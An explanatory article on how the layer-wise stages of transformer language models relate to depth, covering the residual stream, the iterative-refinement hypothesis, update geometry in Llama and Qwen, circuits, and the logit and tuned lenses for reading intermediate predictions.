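# How the layer-by-layer stages of processing change as language models grow deeper

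## Layers, the residual stream, and the ways a deeper model could differ

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different learned weights. The number of layers is the model's depth. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, comes in versions with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a later family from Alibaba, has 64.

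Training, not the architecture, determines what each layer does, yet researchers keep finding that layers near the input behave differently from layers in the middle or near the output. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes four stages of processing, which begin with assembling word fragments into words and end with sharpening the prediction. The models studied have between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. If these stages are a general feature of transformers, they should relate to depth in some regular way, so that someone who has mapped a 28-layer model can say roughly where to look in a 48-layer one. It isn't obvious what that relation would be.

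### One token's path through the stack

When a model processes the prompt "The capital of France is", it first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The row for the last token, "is", is that token's starting state, h₀. The row's length is the model's width, which is 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest.

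The state then enters the first layer, which has an attention part and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). In the "pre-norm" design of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, a layer that receives the state h computes

    h'     = h  + Attention(Norm(h))
    h_next = h' + MLP(Norm(h'))

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. In a pre-norm model it acts only on the copy that goes into each part, leaving the running vector unchanged. Attention combines information from the states of earlier tokens in a weighted mixture. It is the only step that moves information between positions, so it is how the state at "is" can pick up something about France. The MLP works on each position separately.

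Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the name "residual stream" for this running vector, and the name has stuck. What one layer adds to the stream is its update, the sum of its attention output and its MLP output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measure it as the state after the layer minus the state before. Write u₁ for the update of layer 1, and so on up to layer L, and the final state is a plain sum:

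    h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + ... + u_L

Much of the research on stages depends on this sum. Every layer reads and writes a vector of the same width, so an experimenter can skip a layer and still give the next one an input of the right shape, or feed the state from halfway up directly to the output machinery. The sum can mislead, though, because each layer's update depends on the updates before it. Skipping layer 5 removes u₅ and also alters every later update.

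After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities are the model's prediction for the token after "is".

One family in wide research use departs from these equations. The Pythia models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built for studying how language models change with training and scale, run attention and MLP side by side:

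    h_next = h + Attention(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))

Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer. The layer's update is still the sum of their two outputs, but the MLP cannot use information from that layer's attention, which only becomes available to the next layer. A 24-layer Pythia model therefore has 24 sequential steps, while a 24-layer GPT-2 has 48, so a layer is not quite the same unit in different model families.

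### Entropy and KL divergence

To say that a prediction "forms" or "sharpens" at some layer, one needs numbers for it. Lad and colleagues use two, as do many others. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

    H(p)     = - sum of p_i × log2(p_i)
    KL(p‖q)  =   sum of p_i × log2(p_i / q_i)

With base-2 logarithms both come out in bits. Suppose that the vocabulary held only three tokens, and that someone read a prediction out of the stream at two intermediate layers as well as at the end. (The figures are invented.)

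| State | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "the" | Entropy | KL from the final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 bits | 0.28 bits |
| After layer 20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.92 bits | 2.10 bits |
| Final | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 bits | 0 |

With the final prediction as p, the KL sum for layer 10 is 0.8 × log2(0.8/0.5) plus twice 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.25), which is 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28. Layer 20's prediction has the same entropy as the final output but favors the wrong city, so its KL divergence is far larger than that of layer 10, whose prediction is less confident. Falling entropy therefore shows that a prediction has narrowed, but we need the KL divergence to determine whether it has narrowed toward the model's final answer.

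KL divergence also depends on the order of its two arguments. Swapping them for layer 10 changes the value to 0.32. With natural logarithms, the original order gives 0.19. Absolute values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and it is usually safer to compare the layer at which each curve bends.

### What extra layers could do

A layer's absolute depth is its number, counted from the input or sometimes from the output. Its relative depth is that number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 14 of 28 has a relative depth of 0.5.

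Papers count layers differently, which can cause off-by-one errors in relative depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, number layers from zero, so they add one before dividing to get relative depth. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 29 layers for two Qwen2 models that have 28, presumably because it counts the embedding output as a layer. An error of one layer changes relative depth by less than 0.04 in a 28-layer model, which hardly matters, but by 0.17 in the smallest Pythia model, which has 6 layers.

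Csordás and colleagues matched layers directly between two models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. What might the 20 extra layers be for?

The extra layers might stretch every stage by the same factor, 48/28 or about 1.7. Each stage would then keep its share of the stack, and layer 14 would correspond to layer 24. The deeper model would do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues found that this match fit best in the one pair of models they compared.

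A deeper model might keep the early layers of a shallower one and add new layers after them. Layer 14 would then do the same thing in both models. There is some reason to expect this if depth is a hierarchy, with simple features first and abstract ones built on them. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, call that view compositional assembly and predict that, if it is right, models of different depths should have similar early representations at the same layer number. If the extra layers instead only subdivide existing work, the typical layer's update should shrink as models get deeper.

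A third possibility is that both ends keep a fixed length and only the middle grows. Turning word fragments into words may take a few layers however deep the model is, and so may turning a finished representation into scores. If four layers at each end were fixed, going from 28 layers to 48 would lengthen the middle from 20 layers to 40.

We can also count from the output. Layer 14 of the 28-layer model has 14 layers above it, as does layer 34 of the 48-layer model. These layers would be the right match if the later part of the stack kept its length and the new layers were added before it. The table compares the four ways of counting for an early, a middle and a late layer.

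| Layer in the 28-layer model | Same relative depth | Same count from input | Same count from output | Four fixed layers at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 (rounded) | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 14 | 24 | 14 | 34 | 24 |
| 25 | 43 (rounded) | 25 | 45 | 45 |

Proportional stretching and a longer middle predict the same result for layer 14, so testing only the halfway point can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ near the ends, but by only two or three layers, which is close to the error that a careless counting convention introduces.

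The last possibility is that the extra layers perform new kinds of computation that have no counterpart in the shallow model. This possibility concerns what the layers compute, and it is compatible with more than one of the columns above. Layers added after a fixed early part, for example, could do something new or repeat what the layers below them do. Measures that only locate a change, such as the layer at which entropy falls, cannot distinguish these cases, so a proper test has to compare the states themselves. Csordás and colleagues reason that if the deep model did something new, a linear map from the shallow model's states should fail to predict many of the deep model's states, and the number of deep-model layers it could predict should stay close to the number of layers in the shallow model.

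Proportional stretching must fail at some point in very shallow models, because layers come in whole numbers. A final stage that takes up a tenth of the layers would span almost five layers in a 48-layer model but only about half a layer in a 6-layer one, where a single layer would have to do that stage's work along with other work. A stage that seems "new" in a bigger model may be visible only because it now has layers of its own.

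### Why depth is hard to isolate

Isolating the effect of depth would require adding layers to a model, retraining it and changing nothing else. Laboratories don't build model families that way, because increasing depth alone is rarely the best use of a training budget. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, depth rises from 12 layers to 48, width roughly doubles and the parameter count grows from 124 million to 1.5 billion. OpenAI also scaled the initial weights of the residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of such layers, so the scaling factor in the 48-layer model is half that in the 12-layer one. Any of these changes could cause a difference between the two models.

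Width also increases with depth in sets of models made expressly for research. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses seven models based on the Qwen3.5 design, with 8 to 32 layers, and each model's width is exactly 64 times its number of layers. No statistical method can separate the effect of depth from that of width within such a set, because the ratio between them never changes.

Where they vary a little more freely, a regression can try. Liu and colleagues model a language model's loss (its average prediction error) as a sum of separate terms:

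    L = c_m / m^α_m  +  c_ℓ / ℓ^α_ℓ  +  c_D / D^α_D  +  L_0

Here m is the width, ℓ the depth, D the amount of training data, and L₀ the error that no model could remove. The researchers judged that most open model families cover too narrow a range of widths and depths to estimate the formula's seven constants, so they used around 200 data points reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla training runs. Csordás and colleagues took a broader sample, 132 base models from a public leaderboard, and found that depth predicts benchmark performance even after controlling for width and feed-forward size. This is decent evidence that depth matters for performance, but it doesn't show where stages fall. They also grouped the models by family, which controls only roughly for differences in training.

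The amount of training data differs widely between model families. The Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens each. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives about 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, and 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5, or 60 times the Pythia figure. Data can also vary within a family. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the smallest Qwen2 model, which is also the shallowest, trained on 12 trillion tokens with a looser quality filter, while the other dense models trained on a more strictly filtered set of about 7 trillion.

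Pythia is the best-controlled of the published families, because every model in it was trained on the same text in the same order and with the same batch size. Two pairs of its models also happen to help separate depth from width. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, so a difference between them cannot come from the number of layers. The 1.0B and 1.4B models have 16 and 24 layers, but share a width of 2,048 and have about 50 million parameters per layer. This second pair is about as close to a pure change of depth as a published family gets, though Biderman and colleagues gave the deeper model twice as many attention heads and a learning rate a third lower, and 24 layers is not very deep.

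Qwen 2.5 offers a similar check at larger scale. Qwen's published table lists 28 layers for both the 1.5B and 7B models, but 36 for the 3B model. Ranking the family by parameter count therefore gives a different order from ranking it by depth, and a plot of a stage boundary against "model size" may hide the effect of depth. In the preceding generation, Qwen2, the 1.5B and 7B models have widths of 1,536 and 3,584 at equal depth. The Qwen 2.5 pair doesn't isolate width perfectly, because the smaller model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding while the larger uses two, and this difference could affect any prediction read out of the middle layers. But if a stage boundary falls at a different layer in each of these two models, the number of layers cannot be the reason.

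## Iterative refinement: how each layer adjusts the running estimate

A layer adds its update to an existing vector, the residual stream, so it can leave most of its input unchanged. According to the iterative-refinement hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough estimate of the next token from early on, and most layers only improve it slightly. If so, a deeper model would mostly split the same work as a shallower one into smaller steps. In the older view of depth as a hierarchy, the extra layers could do something new.

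### Origins in image networks

The hypothesis comes from work on residual networks (ResNets), image classifiers from 2015 whose blocks add their output to their input, as transformer layers do. Researchers had found that removing almost any single block from a trained ResNet did little damage. This would be surprising if each block relied on an entirely new representation from the block below. One explanation is that the network acts as an ensemble of many shallower ones. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed iterative refinement as another explanation in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*.

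A ResNet consists of several stages. All blocks within a stage work on arrays of the same dimensions, and a projection changes the dimensions between stages. Greff and colleagues proposed that the first block of a stage computes a rough version of a set of features, that the remaining blocks improve it, and that new kinds of features appear only after a projection. If so, removing a block makes the next block's input a little worse but doesn't change the kind of input it receives.

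To make this precise, they treated each block's value for a feature as an estimate. If a is the value after some block and A is the value on which the feature finally settles, they require that

    E[a − A] = 0

where E is the average over inputs. A block may be wrong about a particular image, but its values can't be consistently too high or too low, and so the updates must average zero as well. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The mean error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. This is weaker support than it sounds. If we take a stage's last output as the value on which its features settle, a random walk whose steps average zero would pass both checks too.

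Transformers have no such projections, so if the account applied to them unchanged, the whole stack would be a single stage that refines one level of features. The design does not determine where the boundaries between Lad and colleagues' four stages should fall.

### Updates that lower the loss

A test that doesn't require knowing where a feature will settle came a year later, from Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Let ℒ(h) be the loss that results from sending the state h straight to the final classifier. For a language model, this is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. The gradient g of ℒ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When a layer adds a small update u, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

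    ℒ(h + u) ≈ ℒ(h) + u · g

Suppose that the state has only two dimensions and that g = (2, −1). The update (−0.1, 0.1) has a dot product of −0.3 with the gradient, so it lowers the loss by about 0.3. The update (0.1, 0.2) is perpendicular to the gradient and leaves the loss roughly where it was. Expanding around one layer after another gives the loss of the whole stack:

    ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_0) + u_1 · g_0 + u_2 · g_1 + ... + u_L · g_(L−1)

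Here g_0 is the gradient at the starting state, g_1 the gradient after the first layer, and so on. Training lowers the left side, which pushes the dot products toward negative values. A layer with a negative dot product does something like a step of gradient descent on the state rather than the weights.

The derivation is reliable only where updates are small, because the terms it drops grow with the square of the update. It also constrains only the sum of the layers' terms, so a few layers with large negative terms could lower the loss while the others contribute nothing, or even raise it temporarily while preparing something useful.

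Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient in ResNets trained on small images. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.) It was negative for every block, and more negative in higher blocks. The higher blocks of the deeper networks had the most negative values, although those networks differed in other ways too. The lower blocks made larger updates. In two of the four architectures, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, while later blocks changed it far less. The researchers concluded that, within a single network, the lower blocks mainly learn new representations and the higher blocks mainly refine them.

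How much these cosines prove depends on how the gradient is computed. It can be computed by sending the intermediate state directly to the classifier, as in the derivation, or by tracing the loss back through all the remaining layers. Only the direct method tests for refinement. With the other method, to first order, any layer whose removal would hurt the model gets a negative dot product, even if the layer computes an intermediate result that no classifier could use yet. In a ResNet with several stages, the early states have different dimensions from the classifier's input, so the gradient there has to pass through the later blocks. Negative cosines in those early blocks therefore show only that the blocks are useful, which we would expect even without refinement.

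An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeats the ResNet measurement on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model that was modest even by the standards of the time. Over about 16 million tokens, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time in every layer, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

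A cosine of 0.05 is small, but chance can't explain it. The researchers joined the updates for 2,048 tokens, with 4,096 numbers each, into one vector of 8,388,608 dimensions. Two random vectors with that many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, and only one random pair in twenty had a cosine below −0.0006. The strongest observed values are about eighty times larger in magnitude. However, random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because real states are concentrated in a small part of the available space. A cosine of 0.05 also means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The updates do lean toward a better prediction, but the cosine doesn't show what the other 99.75% does.

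The result also covers only one model of one depth. Whatever the layers do, their improvements must add up to the total fall in loss. If a 64-layer model ends with only a slightly lower loss than a 32-layer one, its average layer must contribute about half as much. Smaller average steps alone are therefore not evidence for refinement. The hypothesis makes the stronger claim that the improvement is spread over many layers.

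The argument doesn't depend on attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied the same view to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures with pre-norm residual blocks, and found that intermediate predictions improved steadily with depth there too. They were unsure whether the view fits the original post-norm transformer, which normalizes the running vector after each addition.

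### Update sizes and directions in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues studied refinement without using a loss at all. Their main subject was Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model that Meta released in 2024. For each layer they compared the update u with the state h that enters the layer:

    relative size = ‖u‖ / ‖h‖
    cosine        = (u · h) / (‖u‖ × ‖h‖)

The double bars stand for the length (norm) of a vector. This cosine compares the update with the stream, not with the gradient.

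The relative size is fairly steady in the first half of the stack. It drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, with 32 and 126 layers, also show a sharp drop near the middle.

Addition alone would make later updates somewhat smaller relative to the stream, because the stream gets longer as updates accumulate. If every update had length 1 and pointed in a new direction, the stream would be about √n long after n layers, and the next update would have a relative size of about 1/√n. That is 0.22 after 20 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.13 after 60. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages it. Accumulation therefore explains why later layers tend to change the stream less, but not a sudden drop in the middle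 or a rise at the end, since 1/√n falls smoothly.

The cosine changes sign at about the same depth as the drop. It is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, then largely negative until the middle of the stack, where it turns positive. Hu and colleagues found the same sequence of signs in models of several sizes.

Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine of zero as the layer writing a new feature, in a direction the stream doesn't yet use. They take a negative cosine to mean that the layer erases features and a positive one to mean that it strengthens features already there. On this reading, much of the first half erases features while adding new ones, and the second half strengthens existing ones. Refinement in the ordinary sense would then take place in the second half.

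They give two limits to this interpretation. First, models probably store many more features than the stream has dimensions (superposition), so the features can't all be perpendicular. Writing a new feature will therefore also look like strengthening or erasing some old ones. Second, a layer can erase and write in the same update, and the cosine reflects only the erasing. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and the update is (−1, 5), the cosine is −0.20, which looks like erasure, but 96% of the update's squared length is new material.

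Positive values are also hard to interpret because of the pre-norm design. An update exactly parallel to the stream has a cosine of 1 but only lengthens the stream, and normalization removes the extra length before the next layer reads the state. Strengthening therefore matters only when some features gain relative to others, and a single cosine per layer can't show which ones gained.

Norms and cosines also give most weight to the largest part of an update, which may not be the most important part. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) separates each update into a dominant part, which a restricted function of each token's own state can reproduce, and a remainder. The full update points in almost the same direction as the dominant part, but Yoo finds that the functionally significant computation is concentrated in the remainder. If so, the curves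 for Llama mostly describe the dominant part and reveal little about that computation.

The sample is also small. Unless they note otherwise, Csordás and colleagues computed their results on 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The other Llama and Qwen models they tested gave similar cosine curves, which makes an accident of sampling unlikely, but ten math problems are weak evidence for claims about text in general.

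### Layers that undo the previous layer

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that much of the reversal behind negative cosines with the stream comes from layers partly undoing the previous layer's update, rather than removing older information to make room. They compared the updates of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the stack. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or mildly aligned.

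This seems wasteful, because only one layer can use the information before the next one partly removes it. But the pattern emerges during training rather than directly from the architecture. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They also found that the next layer cancels some directions and reinforces a smaller set of others. They describe this as "propose-and-reject", in which a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

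Some of the "erasing" in the first half of Llama could be this kind of correction rather than the removal of old features, since the stream that enters a layer includes the previous layer's update. If that update is 0.3 times as long as the stream and the next layer's update has a cosine of −0.2 with it, this contributes −0.06 to the next update's cosine with the stream, which is a modest share of the erasing.

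The finding is also consistent with refinement, because gradient descent with steps that are too large overshoots, and each step then partly reverses the last one. But it rules out the simple picture in which every layer adds a small improvement that later layers keep. The reversal is absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be because those models were trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. A researcher who compared a 12-layer GPT-2 with an 80-layer Llama could easily mistake this difference between families for an effect of depth.

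Whether the estimate gets closer to its final value depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose the final state has a length of 10. An intermediate state of length 2, at a right angle to it, lies 10.2 away. A later state of length 6, with a cosine of 0.3 to the final state, lies 10.0 away, so the direction has improved a lot while the distance has hardly changed. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) report in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* that, in the six models they studied, a state's direction and its ranking against the final states of other contexts could improve while its distance to its own final state stayed about the same.

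### Circuits across layers

Many interpretability researchers instead look for circuits, which are small sets of components in different layers that carry out a specific computation together. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, and treat each name as one token. An attention head in an early layer adds information to the state at "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer uses that information to locate "Lovelace" and copy it into its prediction, so the later head depends on the earlier one's output.

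This looks like staged computation and is hard to describe as a series of small corrections to one estimate. The early head doesn't improve the prediction at "Lovelace". Its output is useful only at another position, some layers later.

Csordás and colleagues found traces of such circuits in the same Llama model. They subtracted one layer's update from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread further, and measured how much the later layer's own update changed. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, the effects were weak for most pairs of layers but strong for a few. The layers in these few pairs were often not neighbors.

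Both descriptions can be true of one model because they apply to different quantities. The refinement measurements average over whole updates, whereas a circuit may use only a few directions in the stream. Since each update is added to the stream, it can contain a large part that adjusts the current prediction and a small part that a particular head will read ten layers later. The small part would barely affect the layer's norm or cosine. Lower layers can also do more construction and upper layers more refinement, as Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded for ResNets. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies transformers for tabular data, presents iterative inference as one of two compatible hypotheses.

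### Predictions that separate refinement from staged computation

If both descriptions can hold at once, the next question is which one mostly fits each layer. We can't tell from norms and cosines, but several experiments could show it.

If each layer refines a running estimate, predictions read directly from successive layers should improve gradually, whereas with a staged computation they could stay poor for many layers and then improve suddenly. Refinement should also make a network less sensitive to the order of its layers, though Greff and colleagues warned that a network might come to depend on a particular order of refinements.

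A strictly iterative procedure applies the same function at every step, so another test is to repeat a single block. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained 110-layer ResNet for 20 extra steps. The state exploded until they scaled the block's output down. With the scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, which suggests that some of the block's work can be repeated. However, there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the full test set got worse.

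A more direct test is whether later layers depend on earlier ones. Skipping layer 45 should change layer 50's update a lot if layer 50 builds on a result from layer 45, but hardly at all if layer 50 refines the prediction independently. Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn and recorded the largest relative change in each later layer's update. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later updates, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them, even though it changed the output about as much. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is better evidence than the cosines that the second half mostly refines the prediction. The pattern doesn't hold in Qwen 3 32B, where the early layers seemed to work independently and the model only began to combine information from earlier tokens around layer 40.

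A model that works through problems in steps should also use more layers on harder ones. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase on competition math or on questions that require several facts, using 20 examples per difficulty level. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test using short family stories, where the model must combine between 2 and 10 relationships and answer with one word. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier when there were few relationships to combine than when there were many. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Extra layers may not explain why larger models differ from smaller ones, since Qwen 2.5 7B is no deeper than the 1.5B version.

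A refining process might also settle sooner on easy cases, so an earlier answer doesn't distinguish it from staged computation. Curth and colleagues' other experiment distinguishes the two better. They replaced single states in one run with states from another to trace when information about a relationship reached the final token. Models generally used more layers to gather this information when the chain was longer, as staged computation predicts but a fixed schedule of refinements does not. The researchers call the overall evidence in pretrained models limited, and they had at most 30 examples for each combination of model and chain length.

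## Reading predictions from intermediate layers in small and large models

If layers refine a running estimate, we should be able to read that estimate partway through a model and find it slightly better after each further layer. This is easy to try because the state after every layer has the right shape for the unembedding matrix. Researchers call these methods lenses. The two main ones, the logit lens and the tuned lens, can give very different results for the same layers, so any claim about when larger models' predictions settle depends partly on the lens.

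### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist. It skips every layer above a chosen layer ℓ and sends the state h_ℓ straight to the output:

    LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) × W_U
    p_ℓ            = softmax(LogitLens(h_ℓ))

Norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is its unembedding matrix. The final state is h_ℓ plus the updates from all later layers, so using the lens is equivalent to setting those updates to zero. At the last layer there are no later updates, so the lens gives the model's actual prediction.

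The post applies this to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and turns each state of 1,600 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. One test text is the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. At "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model has to continue a word that its tokenizer splits in two. The top token in some intermediate layers was "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", a neuroscience term that completes the word but doesn't fit the topic. Later layers replaced it with "oregressive", the correct continuation. Further on, at "175", the top token was first "million" and finally a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The lens shows convergence on the model's own final answer, which can be wrong.

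In GPT-2, predictions read from the earliest layers were usually nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and then better predictions, though some texts skipped a phase. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually already ranked near the top.

One prompt behaved differently. It mentions that people sometimes mean a state of matter when they say "plasma", and then continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers, even though the same phrase comes before "plasma" in the earlier sentence. The model must have kept the word in a form the lens couldn't decode and retrieved it late.

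The lens would show only nonsense if a model rotated its state in every layer and compensated later, which it could do without changing its output. The post gives two reasons why this doesn't happen. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the state as it is, and weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, which favors many small changes over one large one. If a computation could be divided freely, ten changes of size 0.1 would incur a tenth of the penalty of a single change of size 1. By this argument, a deeper model should spread the same work over more layers, as in proportional stretching. But the argument applies only to work that can be divided, and some computations need their steps in order.

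### Bias and unreadable states

The logit lens works much less well on GPT-Neo, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. A modified lens that skips the intermediate layers but keeps the last layer helped only partly.

They also measured the lens's bias. They averaged the probabilities that the lens assigned to each token across all positions in a sample of text, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does, even if it were wrong at individual positions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens that the model favors about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them,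 as a geometric average. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure, although the larger model has 75 times as many parameters.

Because of this bias, we can't treat the sequence of readings as a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational belief shouldn't change in a predictable direction, but if the lens always gives "the" too little probability in the middle layers, we know in advance that the probability will rise.

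The lens fails in a different way on BLOOM 560M, a small multilingual model. In more than half of its layers, the top token is often the one the model has just received, not a plausible next one. The same happens with Meta's OPT 125M. The intermediate states of these models may be in a form that the unembedding matrix can't use, so the results don't establish that they start predicting much later than GPT-2 does.

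Belrose and colleagues give two likely causes. First, the updates that the lens sets to zero may be far from zero on average, and the model may rely on that average as a constant. Second, the encoding changes from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the state from then on. The correlations between the other dimensions drift gradually with depth and often change sharply at the final layer.

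### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned map for each layer:

    TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

If the model's width is d, then A_ℓ is a d × d matrix and b_ℓ is a vector of d numbers. The vector substitutes for the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the matrix converts the layer's encoding into the one the unembedding matrix uses. Suppose the state has two dimensions, and the layer stores its evidence for "Paris" in the first while the unembedding matrix reads it from the second. The logit lens would miss the evidence, but a matrix that swaps the two numbers would recover it.

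To train the lens, Belrose and colleagues froze the model and chose A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize

    average over tokens of KL(p_final ‖ p_lens)

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next token, because a lens trained on correct tokens could draw on information in the state that the model never uses for its prediction. Each map started as the identity, which makes it the same as the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total.

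The researchers compared the two lenses by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family they tested, and much lower bias. It also gave readable predictions in the layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B where the logit lens failed, and those predictions approached the final output smoothly.

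GPT-Neo's predictions seem to improve suddenly in the late layers when read with the logit lens, as they might if the model worked in stages. When read with the tuned lens, they seem to improve gradually, as expected if the layers refine a prediction step by step. A sharp bend in a logit-lens curve is therefore weak evidence for a new stage of processing.

The lens can also affect which examples seem to settle early. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. They checked whether Pythia 12B's answers to examples with a high prediction depth had also taken the longest to stabilize during training. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight of them, including two where it was negative.

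### Frequent tokens and later replacements

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to study which tokens the early layers predict. They tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at a random point and recorded the top token at every layer. They sorted tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent, such as "the", make up about a quarter of the text, and those outside the top thousand make up 35–40%.

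At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% at the output. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent made up about 10% of the top-ranked predictions at the first layer and roughly four times that share at the output. About 80% of the first-layer predictions of the ten most frequent tokens had changed by the final layer, as had almost all predictions of tokens outside the hundred most frequent. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their view, a model that has not yet combined much context does best by guessing common words, and it replaces those guesses as it gathers more information.

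The logit lens doesn't reproduce the first half of this result. When Gupta and colleagues used it on the same models, rare tokens dominated the predictions from early layers. The 2020 blog post reports something similar for GPT-2 XL, where early readings were sometimes simple guesses but just as often odd words such as "Garland". Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the logit lens's well-known unreliability on early states. The common words could also come from the tuned lens itself. If a state contains no useful information, a trained lens can do no better than reproduce the model's average output, whose top token is always a common word.

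Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens is biased toward common words. They found that it gave each token about the same average probability in early layers as the model does at its output. This shows that the lens doesn't favor common words overall, but a lens that only reproduced the average output would also pass this test. They also point out that common words dominate only in early layers, although they trained every layer's lens the same way. That doesn't settle the question, because we would expect early layers to contain the least information. Their last test is more convincing, though it covers only one word. They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. The safer conclusion is that early states contain little information about uncommon next tokens,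 whether or not the model is actively predicting common ones.

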